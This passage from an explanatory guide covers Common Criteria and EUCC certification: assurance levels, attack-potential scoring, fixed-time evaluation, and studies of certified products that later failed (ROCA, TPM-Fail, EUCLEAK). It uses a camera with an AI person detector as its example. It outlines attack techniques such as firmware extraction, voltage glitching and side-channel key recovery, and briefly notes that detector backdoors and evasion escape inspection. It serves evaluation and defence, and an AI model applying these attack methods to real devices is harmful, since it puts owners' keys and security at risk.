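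The Common Criteria catalogue includes requirements for access, audit records and encryption, but none that a detector must resist evasion attacks. The vendor would have to define and justify its own.

### What the seven assurance levels mean

Vendors can select assurance requirements one by one, but most start from an evaluation assurance level (EAL). Part 5 of the Common Criteria (2022) defines seven EALs, each a fixed package of requirements. Each package includes one of five levels of vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, which determines how hard the evaluators look for weaknesses and how strong an attacker the product must withstand.

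| Level | Official description | Vulnerability analysis | Attacker the product must withstand | EUCC level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | AVA_VAN.1 | Basic | Substantial |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | AVA_VAN.2 | Basic | Substantial |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | AVA_VAN.2 | Basic | Substantial |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | AVA_VAN.3 | Enhanced-Basic | High |
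| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | AVA_VAN.4 | Moderate | High |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | AVA_VAN.5 | High | High |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | AVA_VAN.5 | High | High |

At EAL1 the evaluators can work without the developer's help, and the security target doesn't need to list threats. At EAL2 the developer has to hand over design information and test results, but this should take little more effort than good commercial practice. EAL4 is the highest level a vendor can probably afford for an existing product line. From EAL5 upwards, vendors usually have to design the product with the evaluation in mind. EAL7 currently suits only products with a narrow security function that evaluators can analyse mathematically.

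A certificate's level under EUCC depends on the vulnerability analysis, not the EAL. A certificate with AVA_VAN.1 or AVA_VAN.2 is "substantial", and one with AVA_VAN.3, 4 or 5 is "high". A vendor could start from EAL2, replace AVA_VAN.2 with AVA_VAN.3, add the evidence AVA_VAN.3 depends on, and get a "high" certificate.

The word "high" is easy to misread because EUCC and the Common Criteria use it differently. In the Common Criteria, "High" describes an attacker of great skill and resources, whom a product must withstand only at AVA_VAN.5. A camera evaluated at AVA_VAN.3 gets a "high" EUCC certificate, although it only has to withstand attackers of the second-lowest grade. The EUCC mark shows the AVA_VAN level beside the assurance level, so a buyer who knows the difference can check.

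In practice, AVA_VAN.3 is also the highest level the camera can reach. EUCC allows AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5 only in two technical domains, smart cards and hardware devices with security boxes, or under a specially listed protection profile. In duly justified cases an exception is possible, but the national authority must approve both the exception and the evaluation method.

### Preparing the evidence: EAL2 and EAL4

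The vendor now has to produce the documents its chosen level calls for. The user guidance and the full security target are the same at EAL2 and EAL4, but much of the rest differs:

| Evidence | EAL2 | EAL4 |
|---|---|---|
| Interfaces | A specification that concentrates on the interfaces enforcing security | A complete specification |
| Design | A basic description | A description module by module |
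| Source code | Not required | Available for all security functions, and evaluators study part of it |
| Development | Version control and secure delivery | Also site security, problem tracking, partly automated version control, and a defined life cycle and tools |
| The vendor's own tests | Evidence of what they cover | An analysis of coverage, with tests based on the design |
| The laboratory's own tests | A sample | A sample |
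| Vulnerability analysis | AVA_VAN.2 | AVA_VAN.3 |

EAL4 therefore gives the evaluators far more to read. A ten-person company may never have written a module-by-module design description, and would then have to reconstruct one from its code. If it licensed the detector's software, the supplier has to let the laboratory see the source code, directly or under a confidentiality agreement. EUCC requires safeguards against disclosure, but the supplier may still refuse, and the company would then have to choose a lower assurance level or change the boundary of the evaluated product.

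The extra evidence helps less with the detector than with the rest of the camera. An evaluator can find a mistake in the login code by reading it, but the model file is millions of numbers, and reading them won't show whether the detector misses people in patterned jackets or contains a backdoor. EAL4 still adds useful checks around the model, such as checking who could get into the development site and swap the file.

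An EAL4 product isn't necessarily safer than an EAL2 product. If vendors make identical claims about two cameras within identical boundaries, the EAL4 certificate is better evidence of security, because evaluators studied that camera more closely and it withstood stronger attackers. But vendors rarely make identical claims. One could get EAL4 for its camera's login function alone, while a competitor gets EAL2 for logins, updates and firmware protection, and the competitor's buyers might well be safer. A deeper evaluation also changes a product only where the vendor fixes what the evaluators find.

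No EAL includes flaw remediation, the family of requirements on how a vendor handles security flaws reported after release. Vendors can add it as an "augmentation", as OpenText and Kyocera did for the products on Combitech's list. For a household camera that will stay on a wall for five years, an EAL2 certificate with flaw remediation could easily be more useful than an EAL4 certificate without it.

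### Independent testing

The laboratory first checks that the camera it received matches the version and configuration in the security target. If the camera isn't already in a known state, the laboratory installs it using only the instructions that customers get. A vendor can fail here for mundane reasons, such as a manual that omits a step its engineers do by habit.

The evaluators then choose which interfaces to test. The Common Criteria manual advises them to test most of the security interfaces at least once, without trying to test everything. From EAL2 upwards, they also repeat some of the vendor's tests to check the results. They must record each test in enough detail for another evaluator to repeat it.

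Innovative features that are marketed prominently, such as "AI person detection" on the box, are strong candidates for testing. But this advice applies to the interfaces of the security functions that the vendor claimed, so it covers the detector only if the vendor put it inside the evaluation boundary and made a security claim about it.

If the camera doesn't behave as specified, the vendor may have to correct the product or its documents, and the laboratory may have to repeat any tests the correction affects. Sampling may also miss a fault in an untested interface. Even testing a detector's interface leaves much of its behavior unchecked. Ten successful alerts in a well-lit corridor would confirm that the function exists, but not how well it performs on a rainy night.

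### Searching for vulnerabilities

Functional testing checks whether the camera does what its vendor claims. In the vulnerability analysis, the evaluators try to make the camera fail. They consider ways to bypass, disable or tamper with the protections, guess secrets, monitor leaks such as radio emissions, and exploit unclear instructions. For this camera, they would look for leftover debugging tools, send it malformed network messages and try to edit the configuration file that holds the threshold.

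The AVA_VAN level determines how they search:

- At AVA_VAN.1 they survey publicly known vulnerabilities.
- At AVA_VAN.2 they also analyse the design documents, without a set structure.
- At AVA_VAN.3 they follow up areas of concern, such as an unusually complicated interface, and have source code to examine.
- At AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5 they plan the search in advance and work through all the development evidence systematically.

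Products at AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 must both withstand an attacker with Basic attack potential, so the two levels differ only in how thoroughly the evaluator searches for vulnerabilities.

Under the manual, evaluators at AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 are expected to know what they could learn from security mailing lists and bulletins, but not from particular conference papers or university theses. From AVA_VAN.3 upwards, their search should include academic work. This difference matters for AI components because researchers have published much of what they know about evasion attacks and backdoors in academic papers and theses. An evaluator at the "substantial" level may know this literature anyway, but neither the vendor nor the buyer can count on that.

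Evaluators check that the vendor implemented a cryptographic algorithm correctly, but they do not assess the algorithm itself for weaknesses. Schemes can arrange a separate assessment of its mathematics.

### Scoring an attack on the camera

When evaluators find a possible attack, they have to decide whether it is easy enough to count as a failure. To work out its attack potential, they add up points for the time needed to find and carry out the attack, technical expertise, knowledge of the product, access to it and equipment.

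A security target might claim that a buyer cannot read the camera's firmware. The firmware contains the model, and a burglar with a copy could test patterns against it at home until one worked.

The first version of the camera stores its firmware unencrypted on a memory chip. An evaluator with some experience buys a camera, opens it, clips a cheap reader onto the chip and copies the firmware within three days. The vendor then encrypts the memory and locks the debugging port. A specialist spends three weeks finding a way to open the port with a voltage glitch, which disturbs the power supply at the exact moment the processor checks the lock.

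| Factor | Published points | Clip-on reader | Voltage glitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, two months 7, three 10, four 13, five 15, six 17, longer 19 | 1 | 4 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | 0 | 0 |
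| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 | 0 | 4 |
| **Total** | | **4** | **14** |

The window of opportunity scores zero in both cases because anyone can buy as many cameras as they like and work on them undisturbed.

The total falls into one of five bands, which *Risk management-based security evaluation model for telemedicine systems* also uses. A product fails if an attacker of the grade it must withstand could carry out the attack:

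| Total | Attacker needed | Highest level the camera can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | AVA_VAN.5 |

The clip-on reader attack scores 4 points, so the camera fails at every level, even AVA_VAN.1. After the fix, the easiest remaining attack scores 14 points, which requires a Moderate attacker. The camera therefore passes at AVA_VAN.3 and could get a "high" EUCC certificate, but it would fail at AVA_VAN.4. Points from different attacks don't offset each other, so a single 4-point attack fails a camera that resists everything else.

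The example passes by a single point. If a second laboratory judged that the glitch takes twelve days instead of three weeks, the time would score 2 and the total would be 12. The camera would then fail at AVA_VAN.3 and qualify only as "substantial". Evaluators often estimate the effort of exploiting a weakness without carrying out the whole attack, and the Common Criteria manual acknowledges that the points are "not mathematically proven". Evaluators must document their reasons, which lets the certification body challenge an estimate. Two honest laboratories could still disagree, so a vendor whose product is near a boundary has good reason to care which one it hires.

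Keeping a design secret also raises a product's score. If the glitch worked only for someone who knew design details shared within one team at the company, that knowledge would count as "sensitive" and add 7 points, for a total of 21, enough to pass at AVA_VAN.4. A competitor's product with the same weakness but an open-source design would stay at 14, because anyone can read the design. The higher score is fair as a measure of attacks today, since the closed product is harder to attack. But it can drop as soon as someone leaks the documents, and the scoring gives the open-source developer no credit for outsiders who might have found and reported the flaw.

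If the assumed surroundings prevent an attack, evaluators may treat it as infeasible whatever its total score. A camera that has an unencrypted memory chip and is open to a 4-point attack could therefore pass if the vendor's security target assumes that strangers can never get hold of the camera.

Evaluators don't have to report every surviving weakness either. *Scheme Note 22*, from the Swedish defence agency FMV, explains that they only need to report those in the next band above the one the product must withstand. At AVA_VAN.2, the 12-point version of the glitch would appear in the evaluation report as a residual vulnerability, but the 14-point version could be left out.

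The generic table doesn't suit every product, so some sectors have adapted versions. One is ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), which covers factors such as how many samples an attacker needs. An ordinary home camera isn't obviously a hardware device with a security box.

### From the laboratory's report to the certificate

The certification body checks that the laboratory's evaluation technical report agrees with the evidence and that the laboratory applied the standard correctly. It can issue a certificate only if both it and the laboratory have finished without objection and are accredited for the product category. A vendor with an unusual product should therefore ask about accreditation before paying for anything.

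The vendor also signs commitments not to advertise the camera as certified before it has the certificate, and afterwards to do so only for the scope the certificate covers. If the certificate covers only the login and encryption functions, calling the product a "certified AI camera" would probably break that commitment. The certificate normally lasts up to five years, and the vendor must stop advertising it if it expires or if the certification body suspends or withdraws it.

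Since the December 2025 amendment, the European Commission has required ENISA to publish the security target for every EUCC certificate, in English as well as the original language. Anyone can look up whether the vendor included the detector and what the vendor assumed about strangers.

### Fixed-time evaluation as a cheaper alternative

A Common Criteria evaluation has no time limit. The laboratory has to complete every task that the chosen level includes, and it can't finish until the vendor's documents are good enough. In a fixed-time evaluation, the number of days is set in advance, and the evaluators do what they can in that time.

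France's CSPN is the best-known example. It usually allots 25 person-days over about two months, plus ten more if the laboratory has to examine the product's cryptography. At an assumed €1,200 a day, the evaluation would cost €30,000, or €42,000 with the cryptography work, before any certification fees and the vendor's own time. The vendor supplies a short security target, the product and its user documentation. The evaluators check that the security functions work and then spend much of their time attacking the product. They do not review a full set of design documents or inspect the development site.

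Germany's equivalent is the BSI's accelerated security certification (BSZ), which also sets the testing effort before work begins. EN 17640, the European standard for this approach, doesn't prescribe a single number of days because scheme owners can adapt it. According to iTeh's description of *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), the standard includes conformance testing, vulnerability testing, penetration testing and cryptographic analysis. It also gives estimated work units for each task, skill levels for evaluators and its own method for calculating attack potential.

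A fixed-time evaluation could suit the ten-person company better than EAL2. It would probably cost less and produce a result sooner, and professional testers would still try to break the camera. The clip-on reader attack would be hard for them to miss. But a glitch that takes three weeks to develop would use up most of a 25-day evaluation, so they would be less likely to find it. They would also have no particular reason to look into how the company protects its training data. A pass means that a competent team found nothing serious in the time available, so the team's competence matters even more than in a Common Criteria evaluation.

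A vendor can't convert a CSPN certificate into an EUCC one, because EUCC requires the Common Criteria. If it expects to need both, it should write its first security target with the second evaluation in mind.

### What the 2026 edition changed

ISO and IEC published a new edition of the standard and of the evaluation manual in May 2026. For most vendors the differences are small. Part 1 has updated terminology, corrections and clearer rules for claims about packages and add-on modules. The functional catalogue has a new structure, revised dependencies between requirements and new notes on how to fill in the blanks in requirements. In the part on assurance, ISO/IEC (2026) list only updated terminology and a previously missing developer task on formal security models. The five AVA_VAN levels remain.

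The evaluators' manual changed more. ISO/IEC (2026) reviewed and updated the tasks for every assurance requirement and made the annex on vulnerability assessment normative, or binding. The annex was still informative, or guidance, in the 2024 draft reproduced on the page for CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 18045:2026* (2026). This change could make laboratories a little more consistent, but a vendor may notice little difference because the 2022 manual already expected evaluators to use its scoring approach unless their scheme prescribed another. None of the main changes listed for these parts or for the manual concerns machine learning.

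The newest edition also doesn't automatically apply. EUCC defines the Common Criteria by the 2022 edition, and the December 2025 amendment did not change that definition. EUCC also allows certificates under the older version 3.1 until the end of 2027. Combitech's 2026 entries use the 2022 edition. A vendor starting an EUCC evaluation should therefore confirm the edition with its certification body before writing the security target, because copying a requirement from the wrong catalogue can mean rewriting the document.

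## Judging how much a certificate proves

One way to judge how much a certificate proves is to look at products that passed an evaluation and later failed. Researchers have broken certified products many times, and four cases cover most of the ways it happens:

| Case | Product | Certificate | Time unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROCA | Infineon's code for making RSA keys, used in smart cards and security chips | Common Criteria EAL5+ | About five years, to 2017 |
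| TPM-Fail | A security chip for computers from STMicroelectronics | Common Criteria EAL4+ and FIPS 140-2 level 2 | One to two years, to 2019 |
| EUCLEAK | Infineon's code for elliptic-curve signatures, used on many of its chips | Common Criteria, at AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5 | 14 years, to 2024 |
| Payment terminals | Two card readers used in British shops | Visa approval, and a claim to be "Common Criteria evaluated" | Up to about four years, to 2008 |

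### A key generator that no outsider had reviewed

RSA is a common method for encrypting and digitally signing data. A key pair starts from two large secret primes, *p* and *q*. Their product *N* goes into the public key, and anyone who can work out *p* and *q* from *N* can sign and decrypt as the owner.

Finding large primes is slow on a small chip, so the German manufacturer Infineon used a shortcut called Fast Prime. It built each prime from a power of one fixed number:

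*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537^*a* mod *M*)

Here *k* and *a* are random, *M* is the product of many small primes, and "mod *M*" means the remainder after dividing by *M*. For a 2048-bit key, *M* takes up about 970 of the prime's 1,024 bits, which leaves at most about 54 bits for *k*.

The shortcut leaves a pattern in the public key. Any power of 65537 leaves a remainder of 1 or 10 when divided by 11, so *N* does too, while a sound key could leave any of ten remainders. Similarly, *N* can leave only three of 36 remainders when divided by 37, six of 96 when divided by 97, and two of 330 when divided by 331. About one sound key in 158,000 would fit all four patterns. Anyone with a chip and a few of its public keys could have run this check.

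Bernstein and Lange (2017), in *Reconstructing ROCA*, rebuilt the attack from the discoverers' brief announcement before the full paper came out. They had the main ideas within a day and, within a week, working code that ran faster than the announced attack. They started from a 1998 method that recovers *p* from its remainder after division by a large enough number, here one of about 512 bits. *M* is far bigger than that, so the attacker can replace it with a smaller divisor of *M* that leaves fewer possible remainders for *p*, and try each one.

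*Public disclosure*, from CRoCS, the Czech university laboratory that helped find the flaw, put the worst-case cost of renting enough computing power to break a 1024-bit key at $76 and a 2048-bit key at about $40,000. The laboratory had confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys.

There are two accounts of why the evaluation missed the weakness in Fast Prime, Infineon's method for generating RSA keys. According to Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function*, Germany's BSI certified the function, and the process revealed no mathematical weakness. The security company RSA argued in *ROCA BLAMING INFINEON IS THE EASY WAY OUT* (2017) that the security of Fast Prime was never part of the evaluation, because a certificate covers the secure implementation of a function and not the soundness of the function itself. RSA inferred this from public documents. Both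 accounts can be true, since evaluators could have confirmed that the chip ran Fast Prime as designed without checking whether the design was sound. Bernstein and Lange asked whether BSI had never requested a justification or had accepted a bad one. They noted that a journalist who questioned BSI apparently got no answer.

The discoverers also blamed the way evaluators score attacks, which rates an attack as harder if it requires secret information. Infineon never published Fast Prime, which made it look harder to attack and hid it from the mathematicians most likely to object to it.

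### Leaks that evaluators already knew to look for

TPM-Fail and EUCLEAK both attack ECDSA, a signature method that uses elliptic curves. To sign a message, the chip picks a fresh secret number *k* and combines it with the private key *d* and a digest of the message, *h*:

*s* = (*h* + *r* × *d*) / *k* (mod *n*)

The signature consists of *r* and *s*, and *n* is public. Anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can rearrange the formula to get the private key, *d* = (*s* × *k* − *h*) / *r* (mod *n*).

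A trusted platform module (TPM) is a chip that guards a computer's keys. Some TPMs signed slightly faster when *k*, the secret random number generated for each signature, began with zeros. One fast signature reveals only that *k* was small, but enough of them together reveal the private key *d*. *TPM-FAIL* (2020) reports recovering the key from a certified STMicroelectronics chip with fewer than 40,000 timings, and from Intel's TPM with about 1,300 timings in less than two minutes.

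A narrow boundary can't explain this failure, because a TPM's purpose is to protect keys. The researchers conclude, in a summary quoted in *TPM—Fail TPM meets Timing and Lattice Attacks* (2019), that Common Criteria testing "may miss attacks that have explicitly been checked for".

The EUCLEAK attack exploits the division by *k*. On Infineon's chips, the time this step took depended on the secret, and the security researcher Thomas Roche detected the variation in the chip's electromagnetic emissions. An attacker needs physical access, expensive equipment, custom software and considerable skill, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes later work at the consultancy NCC Group to reproduce the attack.

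Roche counted about 80 Common Criteria evaluations that did not catch the flaw, but probably far fewer of them had a real chance to. A company that builds on a certified chip usually has to show only that it uses the chip as instructed, so most of those evaluators had little reason to re-examine the signing code.

Certifiers can fairly say that nobody had published these attacks when the products passed, but the types of weakness were already known. Infineon attributed ROCA to "advanced mathematical methods" that the researchers had developed, though the core method was from 1998. *TPM-FAIL* describes the countermeasure to its attack, code that always takes the same time to run, as a known technique that is hard to implement correctly. A certificate therefore gives a buyer little assurance against attacks that appear after its date, and incomplete assurance against earlier ones.

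### Protection that stops short of the attack

Cambridge researchers Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) examined two payment terminals, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, in *Thinking Inside the Box*. Both had sensors to wipe the terminal's secret keys if someone broke in. But the customer's PIN travelled to the card unencrypted, along a wire that the sensors didn't protect. On the Ingenico, the researchers reached this wire with a bent paperclip through an opening behind a removable cover. On the Dione, they drilled a tiny hole and pushed in a needle. A criminal who recorded the traffic would have the PIN and enough data to make a magnetic-stripe copy of the card that would work in machines that didn't check the chip.

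The industry called the terminals "Common Criteria evaluated", but the British certification body had not certified them, and the evaluation reports were secret. A shopkeeper could hardly have been expected to know that "evaluated" did not mean "certified".

The network camera with certificate SERTIT-115 is the closest real example to a home security camera. Its certification report assumes that attackers have "no chance to connect any malicious devices into the local network". The laboratory therefore had little reason to test the network interface, which is how most attackers would approach a camera. Few owners could meet that assumption, especially if they give guests their Wi-Fi password.

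A certified product can also be vulnerable because its maker misused another company's certified component. The certified Athena IDProtect smart card used a certified cryptographic toolbox from the chip maker Atmel. The toolbox's documents described a set of secure functions and a set of fast ones with no protection against power analysis. The card probably called the fast ones by mistake, which exposed it to the Minerva timing attack. Both certificates were genuine, but the card maker hadn't met the toolbox's conditions of use.

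A certificate also covers a design, but a factory can still make defective units. In *Coppersmith in the wild*, Bernstein, Chang and colleagues recovered secret keys from Taiwan's citizen cards, which had FIPS 140 and Common Criteria certification. CRoCS traces those weak keys to a manufacturing defect in some of the cards. A laboratory won't find such a defect if the few samples it tests are good.

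Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) found in *Chain of trust* that some vendors responded to a newly disclosed vulnerability by narrowing the scope of certification instead of fixing the flaw and seeking a new certificate. They accept that this can be justified, for example when nobody can update the component. But the newer certificate covers less than the old one, and buyers have to compare the two security targets to find out.

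### What thousands of certificates show

Four failures don't show how common failure is. For *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) collected the public records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates. Their software converts the reports and security targets to text, extracts identifiers and claims, and compares each product's name, vendor and version with the US National Vulnerability Database. Two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates, and 89% were correct.

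The software linked 3,114 vulnerabilities to 362 of the certified products, or about 7%. The true share is almost certainly higher, because the software could match only 684 products to any product record in the database. Just over half of those 684 had a vulnerability, but that share is probably too high, because the database tends to create a record when somebody reports a flaw. The researchers dropped smart cards from the rest of the analysis because that industry rarely reports flaws to the database.

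About 41% of the vulnerabilities were public before the product was certified. Evaluators may have overlooked some of them, and vendors may have patched others without changing the product's version number, but the public documents don't show which happened in each case.

The study also tested whether higher levels go with fewer flaws, using Spearman's ρ, which measures how closely two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1. EAL had no detectable correlation with the number of vulnerabilities (ρ = −0.02). It had a modest negative correlation with their average severity (ρ = −0.28), and the level of vulnerability analysis had a slightly stronger one (ρ = −0.34). Janovsky and colleagues call the severity relationships strong, but squaring ρ shows that the rankings share only about 8% of their variation for EAL and 12% for vulnerability analysis. The products also differ in type and in how much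 attention they get from researchers, so the assurance level may not be the cause.

Flaw remediation, the optional requirement on handling reported flaws, showed no such benefit. Products whose vendors claimed more of it had, if anything, slightly more vulnerabilities and more severe ones. This could mean that vendors with a good process publish more of what they find.

The researchers read 25 maintenance updates that followed a vulnerability, and some were troubling. One fixed three flaws that were already public when the product was first certified three years earlier. Another left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the manual to keep it switched off. Several relied on the argument that a flaw was outside the evaluated boundary, with the reasons given in a document the public can't see.

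*Chain of trust* examined how certified products depend on one another. By then there were 5,394 of them, and the researchers linked two products whenever one's documents cited the other's certificate. They labelled 400 links by hand and trained a classifier to distinguish reuse of a component from a reference to an older version, with an error rate of roughly 10%. About 62% of smart cards reused a certified component, compared with under 3% of products unrelated to smart cards. More than 10% of all certified products depended on a dozen components. The most used was an Infineon chip sold with the ROCA library, which 77 other products depended on.

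Tracing these links by hand is hard, as Estonia's experience shows. In June 2017 an Austrian notice warned EU governments about ROCA, but it named two products built on Infineon's chips, not the chips themselves. Estonia's government did not learn that its identity cards were affected until September, shortly before local elections with online voting. Even the sec-certs software, starting from the products in the notice, found more than a hundred related certificates but not Estonia's. The Estonian card used a different chip with the same library, so an expert had to tell the software to search for the library.

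*Chain of trust* also gives evidence on whether a product would get the same verdict in every country. The German and Dutch schemes call for the oldest certificate in a stack of components to be re-evaluated every 18 months. About 1% of Dutch smart-card evaluations relied on an older certificate, compared with 23% in Germany and 19% in France, although the French figure recently fell to 4%. These figures may be slightly too high because some reassessments are unpublished. Even so, a vendor whose chip has an old certificate could probably find a country more willing to accept it.

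### Whether paying the laboratory buys a pass

Anderson's argument that vendors look for an easy laboratory holds only if nobody notices which laboratories are easy. A laboratory that fails a camera risks losing the vendor's business, but one that misses a flaw usually suffers nothing, because the flaw may stay hidden for years and the evaluator can say that the work followed the standard. The standard's wording allows for this. For example, it requires evaluators to determine that a design is an "accurate and complete" version of the requirements, which Ferreira and colleagues say leaves much room for interpretation.

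Most people who study certification accept that the conflict of interest exists. Janovsky and colleagues say it gives laboratories an incentive to pass products that should fail, and they cite earlier work that identified it as one reason NIST moved away from independent test laboratories. Proof that it changes verdicts is harder to find. Nobody seems to have sent the same flawed product to several laboratories and compared the results.

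The best evidence comes from pollution auditing. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had a sample of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution. The temptation to report falsely may be stronger in security, because it is much harder to show that an evaluator should have found a particular flaw than to measure a chimney again.

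Certifiers reply that the certification body reviews the laboratory's work and that accreditors can put the laboratory out of business. Under EUCC, experts from other certification bodies must also assess any body that issues "high" certificates, at least every five years. These checks should catch a laboratory that skips steps or a certification body that approves reports without proper scrutiny. They are less likely to catch a laboratory that completes every step without much curiosity. The tools, steps and results of evaluations are mostly confidential, so outsiders can't repeat the evaluations, and the assessing experts were trained in the same methods.

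EUCLEAK doesn't settle whether the evaluation method or the laboratories were at fault. A flaw that so many evaluations missed suggests a blind spot in the method, since it seems unlikely that every vendor had found a lax laboratory. But the evaluations would also have missed it if all the laboratories did the minimum. A scheme could find out which explanation is right by sending its laboratories test products with known flaws, unannounced, or by assigning laboratories at random, as in Gujarat. Either would be cheap compared with evaluations that can cost hundreds of thousands of euros.

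### What evaluations catch before anyone hears of it

The case for certification rests mainly on flaws that are caught before products are released. Some of the clearest figures come from NIST, which reported in the early 2000s that laboratories testing cryptographic products for its programmes had found security flaws in 80 of 164 cryptographic modules and in 88 of 332 implementations of individual algorithms. These figures are old and cover a narrow kind of product, but they suggest that about half of the modules would have shipped with a flaw without independent testing.

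Certification can also improve a product before the laboratory sees it, because vendors add safeguards they expect the evaluators to demand. These safeguards can make attacks harder. The researchers who extracted a key from Google's Titan security key wrote that attacking such a chip directly is usually very hard, and they first worked out their method on a related card that gave them more control. After EUCLEAK, BSI issued new certificates for three Infineon TPMs with corrected software, so the scheme also gave the vendor a reason to fix the flaw and a way to show that it had.

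A public list of failures can't show how many flaws certification removed. Suppose that 40 of 100 cameras have a serious flaw when they arrive at the laboratories, and the evaluators catch 30 of them. The vendors fix those under confidentiality agreements, and the public eventually reads about the other ten. Another 100 cameras with the same 40 flaws are never evaluated. If researchers study them less and report only five of the flaws, the certified cameras will appear to have twice as many flaws as the uncertified ones, when they actually have a quarter as many.

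The sec-certs data have the same problem, since they contain no uncertified products for comparison. Schemes could help by publishing anonymous counts of the flaws their laboratories find and the vendors fix. Without such counts, the public evidence supports only the modest conclusion that a certificate makes ordinary mistakes less likely within its boundary and is much weaker evidence against a subtle flaw in the method itself.

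### A checklist for reading a certificate

A certificate is usually a page or two long. Most of the information needed to judge how much it proves is in the certification report and the security target, which are normally public for Common Criteria products.

1. **Is it a certificate?** Look for the product in the scheme's own list. "Evaluated", "tested to" and "compliant with" can all mean that no certification body ever approved it.
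2. **Is it the same product?** Compare the exact version and configuration with what is on sale. An update that replaced the camera's detector last month may have moved it outside the certificate.
3. **What is inside the boundary?** Check that it includes the function you are buying. This applies equally to a camera's detector, a terminal's wiring and an AI software framework such as Huawei's MindSpore.
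4. **What does it assume?** Read each assumption and ask whether it will be true where the product will be used. A trusted network or a locked room rules out most homes.
5. **Which attacks does it list?** If the one that worries you isn't among the threats, the laboratory probably had no reason to try it.
6. **How hard did the evaluators look?** Read the AVA_VAN level before the EAL, since it sets the strength of the attacker.
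7. **Who else has reviewed the method?** A published algorithm has had many critics. If the vendor designed its own, ask for an independent review of the design, because the certificate may cover only the implementation.
8. **What is it built on?** Find the certificates of the chip and libraries, check that they are still valid and see whether the vendor followed their conditions of use.
9. **What has happened since?** Note the date, then search for the product and its components in a vulnerability database. The sec-certs website will email you when a certificate's data change.
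10. **Has the boundary shrunk?** Compare the security target with the one for the previous version. If a function has disappeared from it, ask the vendor why.
11. **Who did the testing?** The report should name the laboratory. Its name won't tell you how good the work was, but if the vendor changed laboratories after a failed or delayed evaluation, ask about that too.

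## Getting a certificate accepted by regulators and in other countries

A careful buyer can read a product's security target and decide how far to trust its certificate. Governments that accept foreign certificates, and regulators that treat certificates as proof of compliance with a law, have to decide in advance for thousands of products their officials will never examine. They therefore rely on general rules, which often give a certificate less weight than the laboratory's work justifies and occasionally give it more.

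### What the international arrangement recognises

A little over thirty governments belong to the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. Some members issue certificates and others only accept them, according to Common Criteria India's *International Partners*. The issuers include the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, India, Australia and several EU countries. The UK used to issue certificates and now only accepts them. China is not a member.

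Members of the Common Criteria arrangement recognise two kinds of certificate, according to Common Criteria Portal's *Certified Products*. The first covers evaluations at EAL1 or EAL2, optionally with flaw remediation. The second covers products that conform to a collaborative protection profile, which an international technical community writes with the approval of the arrangement's management committee. These profiles can require assurance activities up to EAL4. If a product is certified at EAL3 or higher without such a profile, the other members treat the certificate as EAL2.

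Members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) used to recognise certificates up to EAL4 for any product. According to BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, the current terms replaced the May 2000 arrangement on 8 September 2014. Members still recognise certificates issued under the old terms before that date.

Profiles get better treatment because they leave less to the evaluator's judgment. The technical community for network devices (ND iTC) publishes its profile with a supporting document that every laboratory must use when evaluating a product against the profile. A Japanese official therefore has a fair idea of what a Canadian laboratory did.

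No collaborative profile exists for the home security camera, so governments outside the EU only have to recognize its certificate at EAL2, whatever level the vendor pays for. They can ignore the source code review, the module-by-module design and the search of academic work that AVA_VAN.3 adds. So they don't have to recognize the part of the evaluation most likely to uncover the patterned jacket.

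### Why the United States may still say no

The US belongs to the arrangement, but recognising a certificate does not commit a government to buying the product. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which the National Security Agency runs, keeps a list of products that agencies may buy for national security systems. NIAP lists a product only if its evaluation showed exact conformance to a protection profile that NIAP has approved. An EAL2 or EAL4 certificate without a profile doesn't qualify.

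Products evaluated by foreign laboratories can still get onto the NIAP list. *One Year of EUCC*, by the evaluation company atsec, reports more than 238 completed evaluations under the Swedish, German and Italian schemes, and 52 products from them on the list. The share varies widely, with 15 products from more than 23 Italian evaluations, 33 from more than 91 Swedish ones and 4 from more than 122 German ones. These figures mostly reflect which customers wanted to sell to American agencies, and the German work goes back to 2002. But they show that one European evaluation can give a vendor access to the American market if the vendor plans for it from the start.

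No approved profile fits the camera, so its vendor can't plan for certification against one. It could ask NIAP or a technical community to write a profile, but that takes years, and a ten-person company has nobody to send to the meetings. Requiring an approved profile therefore favours established products such as firewalls, which have long had them.

### From SOG-IS to EUCC

European governments had a deeper agreement of their own, called SOG-IS after a group of senior officials for information security. They signed it in 1997 and rewrote it in 2010. Members recognised each other's certificates up to EAL4 for any product, and above that for smart cards and hardware devices with security boxes. Membership was voluntary, and several EU countries never joined.

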